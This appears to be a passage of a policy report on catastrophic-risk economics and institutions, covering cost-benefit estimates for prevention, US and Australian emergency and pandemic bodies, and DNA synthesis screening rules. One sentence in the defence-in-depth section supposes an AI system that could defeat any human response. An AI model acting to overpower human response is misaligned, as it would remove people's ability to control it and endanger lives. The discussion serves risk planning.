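They chose cautious inputs. The $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, and they assumed that the government pays everything at the start while the benefit arrives only after ten years. With the department's current figure of $14.2 million, the benefit would be about $1.3 trillion. They estimated that 79 per cent of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the package would pay for itself even if people not yet born were left out. They also thought that a reduction of 0.5 percentage points was more realistic than 0.1. Using 0.5, a 3 per cent discount rate and the department's main value for 2021, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost.

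A package of measures can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of the measures would fail it on their own. If half the $400 billion produced nine-tenths of the $646 billion benefit, the other half would return only $65 billion on $200 billion, and a careful treasury would not fund it. Shulman and Thornley did not estimate the costs and benefits of each measure separately, so their argument supports a large increase in spending better than it supports spending $400 billion in particular.

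The same reduction in risk would avert about 15,400 expected Australian deaths, a benefit worth roughly US$31 billion after discounting at 7 per cent. If Australia paid for the whole package, it would get back about 8 cents for each dollar spent.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately gave concern for distant generations a limited role. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a moral priority, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people would never be born. Shulman and Thornley objected that a government acting on this argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They also thought it would gain little extra safety, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

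The main exception is a refuge, a bunker stocked so that a small group could survive and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they score poorly in a standard analysis. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay to benefit their descendants. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

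### When the loss is permanent

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, gave a lecture in May 2026 that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Shulman and Thornley priced deaths. Leigh asked what economists should do about a loss from which nobody recovers, and he started from a standard formula for social welfare, with one term added:

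W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt, from now to the indefinite future

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from what they consume at time t, and e^(−ρt) discounts later wellbeing. The added term, S_t, equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, and E averages over the possible futures. A recession or war lowers c_t for some years, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, which removes all later wellbeing from the total.

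For a spending figure, Leigh drew on a 2025 estimate by the economist Charles Jones of how much would be worth spending to reduce the existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1 per cent of GDP every year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The figure is above 8 per cent in the main version with that assumption. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, more than seven times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. The range is too wide to set a budget, but even 1 per cent is far more than governments spend on AI safety.

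Leigh also explained why growth alone might not make a country safer. The danger depends on how much dangerous capability and how much defensive capacity have accumulated. Markets build dangerous capability faster than defensive capacity because companies earn too little from safety. Leigh wanted officials to ask how any frontier technology affects both output and the chance of extinction.

The lecture set priorities without committing the government to any spending. Its most practical advice was for Australia to specialise. Leigh suggested that a country of its size would have more influence by excelling in a narrower field, such as biosecurity or evaluating AI systems, than by attempting everything. This fits the arithmetic above, since expertise in one field costs far less than a complete programme and can still be valuable to larger partners.

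### What other benefit-cost studies add

Economists have studied ordinary disasters more thoroughly than global catastrophes. Tseng, Chen and Hwang's *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (*Risks*, 2025) cites a review by Reinhard Mechler that found a median return of about four to one on disaster mitigation. No comparable record of returns exists for engineered pandemics.

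Tseng, Chen and Hwang simulated how much longer humanity would be expected to survive if all human-made extinction risk were halved from 2026 to 2125. The simulation covered up to 1.6 million years, roughly the time humans would have left if they lasted as long as *Homo erectus*, and applied no discount rate. For yearly risks between about 0.07 and 1.5 per cent, halving the risk added 35 to 49 expected years of survival.

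That result varies surprisingly little across such different levels of risk, mostly because of how the simulation is set up. If the yearly risk is R and never changes, humanity can expect to last about 1/R years. Halving R for a century raises the chance of surviving that century by roughly 50 × R when R is small. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 50 years whatever R is, because a smaller risk leaves less to remove but a longer future to protect. The gain would be larger if the world became much safer after 2125, but the simulation does not cover that case.

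The money figures are even weaker, because the article values the gain at $1,315 to $1,831 trillion in one place and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion in another. Multiplying its life-years by its stated income per person gives a figure closer to the higher range. The simulation also omits the cost of halving the risk, so it cannot show whether any particular programme is worth funding. Tseng and colleagues called the research preliminary and left the link to actual policies for later work.

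Shulman and Thornley's study is more useful to an official because it names measures, estimates their cost and follows rules that finance departments already accept.

### Dividing the money between three layers

A government that has decided to spend more must still choose what to buy. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, described three layers of defence:

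- **Prevention** makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts.
- **Response** makes it less likely that a catastrophe, once started, grows to a severe global scale.
- **Resilience** makes it less likely that a severe global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is the product of the three chances of failure. If each layer had a 10 per cent chance of failing, the probability of extinction would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Halving the chance of failure in any one layer would halve it.

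The case for spreading money across the three layers depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on a layer halves its chance of failing, the second billion cuts the remaining chance by a fifth, and the third by a tenth. Spending all three billion on one layer would lower the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.036 per cent, while spending a billion on each layer would lower it to 0.0125 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advised governments to spend substantial amounts on all three layers in most cases.

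But each layer also makes the others less valuable in absolute terms. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer research halves the chance of an engineered outbreak, and wastewater monitoring halves the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone cuts a 1 per cent risk by half a percentage point. Once a government has adopted one, the other cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point. Adding up separate estimates for each measure therefore overstates what the whole programme achieves.

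The right split also depends on the hazard and on what a government is trying to protect. The third layer, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defined it, can succeed even if most people die, as long as enough survive to rebuild. A government concerned mainly with deaths among its own citizens will spend more on the first two layers and little on refuges. If an AI system could defeat any human response, as some researchers fear, nearly all the value would lie in prevention.

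*No Place to Hide*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, found that Australia was resilient across the widest range of scenarios, although it would still need trade and international cooperation. A small country like Australia can justify protecting that advantage alone, because Australians would receive much of the benefit. Protecting it might also help the rest of the world recover, a benefit that a national analysis would leave out.

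### Asteroids, where the numbers are better

Asteroid detection is the best test of these methods, because astronomers can estimate how many dangerous objects exist and count how many they have found. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By April 2025 it had found only about 45 per cent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

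Near-Earth objects are hard to find because many are dark, and telescopes on the ground can observe only part of the sky. In 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres wide on the day it flew past Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit. The next year they spotted another, possibly 200 metres wide, only after it had gone by.

NASA plans to reach the 90 per cent target with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight. Its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its launch slipped from 2026 to 2028, after a funding shortage forced NASA to change its plans. NASA put the cost of development alone at $1.2 billion. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reported that the telescope might launch in 2027. It should need 10 to 12 years to reach the target, so NASA will probably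 get there between 2037 and 2040, about two decades late.

At $14.2 million a life, the $1.6 billion telescope is worth its cost if it averts 113 expected American deaths. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people, so that corresponds to roughly 2,700 expected deaths worldwide, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing an impact that would kill 2.7 million people. Australia, using its own value per life, would need to avert about 400 expected Australian deaths to justify paying the whole cost, so it is better off relying on the American survey and offering help that the survey lacks.

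An asteroid survey saves lives only if someone can deflect a dangerous asteroid or move people out of its path. NASA showed in September 2022 that it could change an asteroid's orbit. This made detection more valuable, because governments with early warning can now try to deflect the asteroid. A cost-benefit analysis should therefore assess detection and deflection together.

Some cheap improvements may also be available. In May 2025, one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor, was overseeing NASA's planetary defence office. The NASA Office of Inspector General judged the management structure and resources inadequate and asked for a long-range plan.

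Asteroids got a numerical target partly because progress against them is easy to count. But RAND's assessment ranks them among the least likely catastrophes, and they should not be prioritized over engineered pandemics just because the data on them is good.

### Guesses and very small probabilities

Most of these probabilities are arguably guesses, especially those for human-made hazards. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) concluded that it is unclear whether a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone, but that both are likely and destructive enough to justify serious efforts to prevent them.

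An analyst can deal with part of the problem by calculating how much a programme would have to lower the risk to justify its cost, rather than guessing how much it actually would. At the current American value of a statistical life, and keeping Shulman and Thornley's other assumptions, their $400 billion package breaks even if it has a 1-in-3,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe within the decade. Ministers can then ask specialists whether that chance is believable, which is easier than asking for an exact figure.

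Estimates of how much a programme would reduce a risk are usually weaker than estimates of the risk itself. Shulman and Thornley's reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the risk they estimated. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the same package would have to eliminate more than half of it to deliver the same benefit, and few people would believe it could. The Office of Impact Analysis advises officials to test estimates by varying the costs and the number of lives saved. This testing matters more than usual for catastrophic risks.

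A related worry is that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify anything. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly avoids this because it counts only a finite loss. Valuing every American life at $14.2 million gives a total of about $4,800 trillion. Lowering the chance of everyone dying by one in a billion would therefore be worth only $4.8 million to the United States and about A$165,000 to Australia.

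A calculation that includes an unlimited future is too sensitive to its assumptions to guide a budget. In Tseng and colleagues' simulation, the benefit becomes infinite if income per person grows by more than 0.01 per cent a year. Discount rates above 0.0001 per cent produce negative benefits at some levels of risk, and governments use far higher rates than that. Even a finite calculation needs care, because economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks. Americans could not pay $4,800 trillion to avoid certain death, because that is about 160 times what their economy produces in a year.

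### Foreigners and later generations

National analyses may count only the benefits to living citizens, so a measure can fail the national test even though it would be worth its cost to the world. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States, but a group of countries could profitably share the cost. The omission hardly matters when a measure passes the national test, because counting anyone else would only strengthen the case for it.

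Such agreements are hard to reach, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a precedent. The United States supported it after its own analysis suggested that the benefits of cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would exceed the costs even if it acted alone. Cuts by other countries increased the net benefit.

Later generations are harder to value, because discounting gives their lives almost no weight. Leigh pointed out that at 5 per cent a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now, which few people would accept. Discounting lives at a lower rate than money would help, but it would not settle whether people who are never born lose anything. Leigh leaned towards counting them. Shulman and Thornley would base the decision on what living citizens are willing to pay, which is easier to defend in a democracy but gives the unborn no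 say.

Officials can at least report the worldwide total alongside the national one. The measure in the table above would avert about 82,000 expected deaths worldwide, of which an Australian analysis would count 280. With both numbers, ministers could decide openly how much weight to give to people in other countries.

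## Putting an institution in charge

Even prevention that is clearly worth its cost needs someone responsible for it, and catastrophic risks rarely belong to one department. An engineered pandemic would involve health, agriculture, defence and science agencies, and each could reasonably expect another to take the lead. Advocates therefore ask governments to put one institution in charge. A government that agrees has to decide whether to create a new body or use an existing one, whether to give the role to an office close to its leader or an agency that runs operations, and whether to establish it by law or by executive decision.

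### The choices

A new body can concentrate on rare disasters because it doesn't also have to handle floods and grant applications, but it starts without staff, contacts or allies in the legislature. An existing agency has all of these, though it may treat an extra duty as a distraction from its main work. Governments often compromise by merging existing organisations. In 1977 American governors asked for a single office to run scattered federal disaster programmes, and President Carter combined them into FEMA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). Australia formed its emergency management agency, NEMA, in September 2022 by merging a recovery agency with the part of the Department of Home Affairs that coordinated emergency responses.

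An office beside the president or prime minister can settle disputes between departments. A former official said in NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* that agencies struggle to coordinate alone and that "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge". But such offices are usually small, and they lose influence as soon as the leader loses interest.

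An operating agency has regional offices, contracts and staff who have worked through real disasters. Some of their experience carries over to unfamiliar problems. FEMA set up a processing centre for Cuban refugees in 1980, and in 2022 and 2023 it deployed 11 times to incidents that the president had not declared disasters. An operating agency's weakness is its low rank, since the head of an emergency agency cannot give orders to the Secretary of Defense.

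A leader can create an institution by executive order in days, and a successor can abolish it just as quickly. A law takes longer to pass but also longer to repeal, and it lets legislators set deadlines, require reports and provide funding. Governments can first set up an interim body by executive order, then legislate once they know what it needs.

### The committee that Congress dropped

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a bill introduced by Senators Portman and Peters in June 2022, would have made the President responsible. It would have required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. A representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience would have co-chaired the committee. With the committee's support, the President would then have had to give Congress the risk assessment,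 a review of continuity plans and a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs.

The committee was still in the bill on 13 December 2022, when Peters reported an amended version to the Senate. That version added the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the US foreign aid agency to the committee. The act that became law ten days later had no committee and gave the assessment to Homeland Security and FEMA.

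The committee would have had the advantage of a co-chair who could take disputes straight to the President. Its members would also have included the Director of National Intelligence, whom the final act leaves out. As a standing body, it would have had a reason to meet during the nine years between one assessment and the start of work on the next.

But the bill gave the committee no budget, no staff and no power to direct its members. Its listed duties covered assessment, planning and exercises, so any work on prevention would have depended on the members' own initiative. Busy officials on large committees also tend to send increasingly junior people in their place. The final act at least names two officials whom Congress can question in public, which is harder with White House advisers, but the assessment was still not finished on time.

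Congress could combine the two designs. Homeland Security and FEMA would keep the work, and a senior White House official would chair a small group with authority to settle disagreements and follow up on the findings.

### What FEMA reform would do to the duty

FEMA was an independent agency until 2003, when Congress put it inside the new Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change narrowed its mission and moved many of its functions to the Secretary. Congress reversed much of this in 2006, after the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina.

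The FEMA Act now before Congress would make the agency independent of the department again and give it cabinet-level status. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026), supporters argue that strained relations between the department's Secretary and FEMA's head can undermine disaster response, and that treating disasters as a branch of national security can do the same. Opponents reply that a reorganisation would take a lot of money and effort without fixing the most pressing problems.

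Moving FEMA out of the department would complicate the assessment required by the 2022 act. The Secretary and the head of FEMA share responsibility for it, and the Secretary now supervises the head of FEMA. After the move, two separate agencies would share that responsibility. The bill provides for liaison offices between them, but Congress would do better to amend the 2022 act to name a single lead.

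The bill would also remove "acts of terrorism" from FEMA's stated mission. That might make it unclear who should prepare for a deliberately released pathogen, even though civilians would need the same food, water and medical care as in a natural pandemic. But a FEMA head with cabinet rank would get help from other departments more easily, and would direct the federal team that responds to nuclear incidents, which the Secretary now directs.

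A House committee approved the bill by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025, and 87 members were co-sponsoring it by the end of June 2026. The full House had not voted on it by mid-July (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*), and nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

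Separately, President Trump set up the FEMA Review Council by executive order in January 2025. One of its chairs, then-Secretary of Homeland Security Kristi Noem, repeated his call to eliminate the agency "as it exists today". The council missed its original deadline by about six months. Drafts proposed cutting FEMA's staff by half, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the final report of 7 May 2026 recommended a staffing review and a smaller workforce without setting a figure. It also proposed making it harder for states to qualify for disaster declarations. Many of the recommendations would need legislation.

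The council wants states to lead disaster response within two to three years and to pay more of the cost. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called that timetable unrealistic in *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*. Many states lack the staff, laws and revenue to take over, and the Texas legislature meets only every two years. The group thought a slower transfer might make disaster aid more sustainable, because the federal relief fund repeatedly runs low.

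Moving responsibility for global catastrophes to the states is a mistake, however gradually it is done. The 2022 Senate bill directed planners to assume that a catastrophe had left state and local governments "largely inoperable" and that the armed forces were too busy to help much. A plan that relies on states to lead would fail under those assumptions. States also have an incentive to free-ride, because the average state would receive only about 2 per cent of the benefit from a national plan. States can reasonably take on more responsibility for ordinary storms, as long as the federal government keeps enough people and supplies for disasters that no state can manage.

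FEMA's new head, Cameron Hamilton, supports the general direction. Trump had earlier fired him as acting chief, but the Senate confirmed him and he took over on 10 August 2026 (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). In November he told a House panel that "stronger states" would make the country more resilient and that FEMA needed lasting reform, but he gave no details (News From The States, 2026, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*).

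### How much spare capacity FEMA has

Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the south-eastern United States within two weeks of each other in the autumn of 2024. On 1 November, only 4 per cent of FEMA's incident management workforce was available to deploy, according to audit findings in HSToday's *GAO: Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. The Government Accountability Office also reported that FEMA began the 2025 hurricane season with 12 per cent of that workforce available.

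These percentages measure spare capacity, and FEMA could send more people to a catastrophe by pulling them off other disasters. But two hurricanes and the existing backlog had occupied almost everyone, and a nationwide disaster would need help in every region at once. The auditors also found that some of the extra staff that agencies sent during the busiest weeks had too little training.

FEMA's workforce then fell by almost a tenth, from about 25,800 employees on 1 January 2025 to about 23,350 on 1 June. Twenty-four senior executives left between late January and the start of June, most of them through a programme to reduce staff numbers. FEMA's legal responsibilities did not shrink. The catastrophic risk duty is especially vulnerable to cuts like these, because a manager who is short of staff will assign people to a current flood before a plan for a disaster that may never happen.

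### The White House pandemic office

Six days after the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law, President Biden signed another act that took the opposite approach to pandemics by creating a White House office, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, to coordinate the agencies. The office opened in the summer of 2023 and took over from the White House teams on COVID-19 and mpox. Its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, according to AHA's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023).

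The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 according to NOTUS, or more than 20 according to its former deputy head, who described its work in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The office coordinated the domestic response to mpox and bird flu, wrote a playbook for outbreaks and surveyed government spending on vaccines, drugs and tests. The former deputy head has an interest in presenting that record favorably, but nobody seems to dispute that the office functioned.

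The Trump administration inherited six of the office's staff in January 2025, and all six had left by the end of June. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert whom NOTUS and other outlets described as the office's new head, resigned in July. The former deputy says Parker never held that post and worked for the National Security Council instead. Whichever account is right, the office that Congress had required was empty for about a year.

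The office reopened in July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The White House put it under Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official on loan from the health department. Brenner was the only person working there when NOTUS reported on it that summer, though a second biosecurity specialist, Rachel Idowu, had returned to the National Security Council. Former officials considered both well qualified but thought two people were far too few. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, which the health research group KFF updates periodically, lists Brenner as director and the post of global health security coordinator as vacant.

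The White House says three of its policy councils handle pandemic preparedness together with the agencies. That could work, since officials could always coordinate outside the office too, but the results so far are not encouraging. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that might make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. The rules had still not been issued a year later, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, has filed requests for the government's current pandemic plans because it could not establish which were in force. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to rebuild White House capacity and update the national strategies.

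### Australia's emergency agency

NEMA coordinates the Commonwealth's part in a crisis and runs disaster grants, but it has no authority over state fire services or police. It is an executive agency, so the Governor-General created it by order on the government's advice and could abolish it the same way, without a vote in parliament. The previous government set up NEMA's predecessor, the National Recovery and Resilience Agency, in May 2021, and the next government merged it into NEMA 16 months later, though its work continued under the new name.

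Good Ancestors argued in a submission to the Department of Home Affairs that the Commonwealth had built its crisis capability around fires, floods and storms, and would have to improvise if anything worse happened. It found that neither the Commonwealth nor the states believed they had the lead on the largest risks. Commonwealth documents gave the states primary responsibility, while state officials assumed that the Commonwealth would handle anything national or global. A 2011 national strategy, which the Commonwealth cites as proof that all governments accept shared responsibility, does not discuss disasters on that scale.

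Victoria's draft biosecurity strategy illustrates the gap. It acknowledged that at least three-quarters of new human infectious diseases since the 1970s had come from animals, but proposed nothing to control such diseases. An agency that thinks of disasters as fires and floods has little reason to read a livestock policy, and Good Ancestors found no public sign that NEMA or Home Affairs had raised animal-borne diseases with the state's agriculture department.

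Tasmania has little reason to pay for a plan for a national catastrophe, because 98 per cent of the benefit would go to other Australians. Good Ancestors estimated that writing a plan and exercising it regularly would cost less than A$1 million a year, whereas a single flood levee can cost more than A$100 million. It wanted national strategies that specify who leads on each type of catastrophe, and civilian capability that does not depend on the armed forces, who would probably be needed elsewhere in a nuclear war or global famine.

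The current crisis framework, published after that submission, partly addresses the criticism. It specifies who leads the response to the most severe crises, but not who is responsible for preventing them. The Strategist's *Burying its head in the sand, Australia is worryingly complacent* (2025) still described the government's many response plans as siloed and aimed at everyday emergencies, and called for a national standard for assessing and planning for catastrophic risk.

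Officials who have run an evacuation centre during a bushfire or flood know how to move supplies, brief ministers and work with the states, and FEMA's record suggests that these skills transfer to other crises. They transfer less well when a crisis lasts for years or requires scientific judgement. NEMA could keep its present structure and add a small permanent team for catastrophic hazards, with its own budget so that its staff aren't diverted to fires each summer.

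### The Australian Centre for Disease Control

Australia has created a separate institution for pandemics, the Australian Centre for Disease Control. An interim centre opened inside the health department in January 2024. Parliament passed a law for a permanent centre in late 2025, and the centre began work as an independent statutory agency on 1 January 2026. The government committed A$251.7 million over four years from 2024–25 to establish it, or about A$63 million a year.

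The centre's main powers are to gather health data from across the country, monitor threats and give governments technical advice on disease and pandemic preparedness. Its director-general holds a statutory office, which makes it harder for a minister to suppress unwelcome advice. The centre cannot close a border or order a lockdown, because Commonwealth ministers and the states keep those powers.

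This division is sensible in a democracy, because restrictions on movement involve more than medical judgement. It also limits what the centre can achieve, since a government can ignore its advice. The centre covers only disease, so it fills just one of the gaps that Good Ancestors identified. Nuclear war and abrupt sunlight reduction still have no equivalent body.

### How institutions fail after their creation

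A president can disable an institution without repealing its law by leaving its posts empty, as happened with the pandemic office. FEMA had a milder version of this problem, with no permanent head for almost 19 months of Trump's second term. Other bodies keep their staff but have no influence over spending, so departments can ignore them. Some are abolished after a change of government. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration dissolved the White House directorate for global health security that its predecessor had set up after the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

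| Institution | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Reorganisation plan approved by Congress in 1978, plus executive orders | Has operated since 1979; lost its independence in 2003 and regained many powers in 2006 |
| Office of National Drug Control Policy | Act of Congress, 1988 | Has operated under presidents of both parties |
| FEMA's National Advisory Council | Act of Congress, 2006 | Trump dismissed all its members in early 2025 |
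| White House pandemic office | Act of Congress, 2022 | Opened in 2023, empty by mid-2025, one official in summer 2026 |
| NEMA | Executive order, 2022 | Operating, but has not yet faced a change of government |
| Australian Centre for Disease Control | Act of Parliament, 2025 | Opened in January 2026; too new to judge |

These cases show that a law is not enough to keep an institution running, though they are too few to prove which design is best. Two of the American bodies that Congress created by statute stopped functioning within weeks or months of a new president taking office. FEMA, which began with a reorganisation plan and executive orders, has lasted 47 years.

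FEMA probably owes its survival to the number of people who depend on it. It sends money to every state, and associations of mayors, counties and emergency managers defend it. The Review Council received more than 11,700 comments when it asked for them, and one outside analysis found that they overwhelmingly favoured keeping FEMA's capacity. The council stopped short of recommending abolition. An office of 15 people that writes playbooks has no comparable supporters, and few voters would notice if it closed.

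The drug policy office is a more useful model for a small coordinator. Congress gave its director the power to review other agencies' drug budgets and certify whether they are adequate, so departments have a practical reason to cooperate. The office has lasted for decades, but that does not prove it has reduced drug use. A catastrophic risk office with the same power could also last for decades without making anyone safer, though it would have a better chance of success than one with no say over budgets.

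A government that wants its work on catastrophic risk to continue after it leaves office should therefore put most of the staff in an agency with other popular functions, and give the central coordinator a legal role in the budget. The law should also name an official to take over if the main post stays empty for more than, say, 90 days, and require the auditor to report any such vacancy to the legislature. A determined president or prime minister could still neglect the work, but the public would be able to see it.

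## Preventing and containing pandemics

Some of the best chances to stop an engineered pandemic come before anyone falls ill, at the companies that make DNA and the laboratories that modify pathogens. Disease-control agencies do most of their work after people have fallen ill.

Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA and RNA to develop vaccines, improve crops and study disease. The same products could help someone build a dangerous pathogen, so advocates want governments to make suppliers check what they sell and who is buying it.

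### How gene synthesis screening works

Before shipping an order, a supplier that screens uses software to compare the requested sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also confirms who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order. Vaccine researchers need some of these sequences, so a match does not prove bad intent, and staff have to consider the order and the customer together. Suppliers also keep records, which help investigators trace purchases and auditors check whether the supplier did the screening.

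Some laboratories own benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA on site. No outside company sees the requested sequences, so the machine itself has to screen them for dangerous DNA.

Industry built much of the system for screening nucleic acid orders before governments required any of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers and keeping records, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

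The main weakness is that a customer refused by a careful company may find a less careful one. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that malicious buyers can exploit weak suppliers because American rules do not bind every private company.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, wants by 2030 to have more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent recognising sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants access to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers. Even if those targets are met, some suppliers won't screen or will screen poorly, so the funder also wants to keep it hard for malicious buyers to identify them.

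### Voluntary codes, funding conditions and laws

| | Voluntary code | Condition on public funding | Legal mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that choose to join | Researchers with public money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Every supplier in the market |
| Main penalty | Exclusion from the group | Loss of funding | Fines and court orders |
| Who can undo it | The companies | The next administration | The legislature |
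| Example | International Gene Synthesis Consortium | US policies of 2024 and 2026 | S. 3741, if Congress passes it |

A voluntary code costs the government almost nothing, but the companies most likely to join are those that would have screened anyway. A funding condition applies to the buyer, so it can change the behaviour of any supplier that sells to universities, but suppliers with only private customers can ignore it.

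A screening mandate closes that gap and may help careful companies commercially. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks screening could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

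The cost of screening looks modest. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a United Kingdom analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar return in the United States. Like all such estimates, this one depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. But if the United Kingdom, with less than 1 per cent of the world's people, can expect to gain more than it spends, governments have little reason to wait for one another.

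### American screening policy since 2024

Under the Biden administration, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. The framework required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that screened. The government relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they did so.

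In an executive order of 5 May 2025 on the safety and security of biological research, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework and asked for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover research without federal funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, welcomed the request for proposals, arguing that agencies needed clearer authority from Congress to regulate DNA suppliers. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (2025), which brings together researchers, companies and officials, strongly supported the order's approach to screening. The replacement did not arrive until 5 November 2026, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts as 15 months late.

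The new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA clearly improves on the old framework because someone other than the supplier will now check the screening. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will set standards, verify the screening services that suppliers use, and run surprise tests of both the suppliers and the services. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. Suppliers must report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesis machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

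A laboratory that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives administrators a strong reason to control purchasing.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed researchers' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some key wording vague and expected a heavy new workload for university biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only inside the United States and only to new machines. Manufacturers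 may offer to buy back older ones, but don't have to.

NIST's funding is the most important of these because the whole policy depends on verification. The bill makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and without that money the government will again have to trust suppliers. Another bill, H.R. 3029, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's screening work from 2027 to 2031. The Senate received it from the House on 21 July 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Even if it passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.

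### The bills to make screening compulsory

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2026. Suppliers would have to screen orders and verify customers. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. The Secretary would have to review the rules at least every two years.

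As introduced, the bill doesn't explicitly require suppliers to keep records, though auditors could hardly do their job without them. It also wouldn't apply to an American company that sold only to foreign customers, which is one reason the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend the bill to exports.

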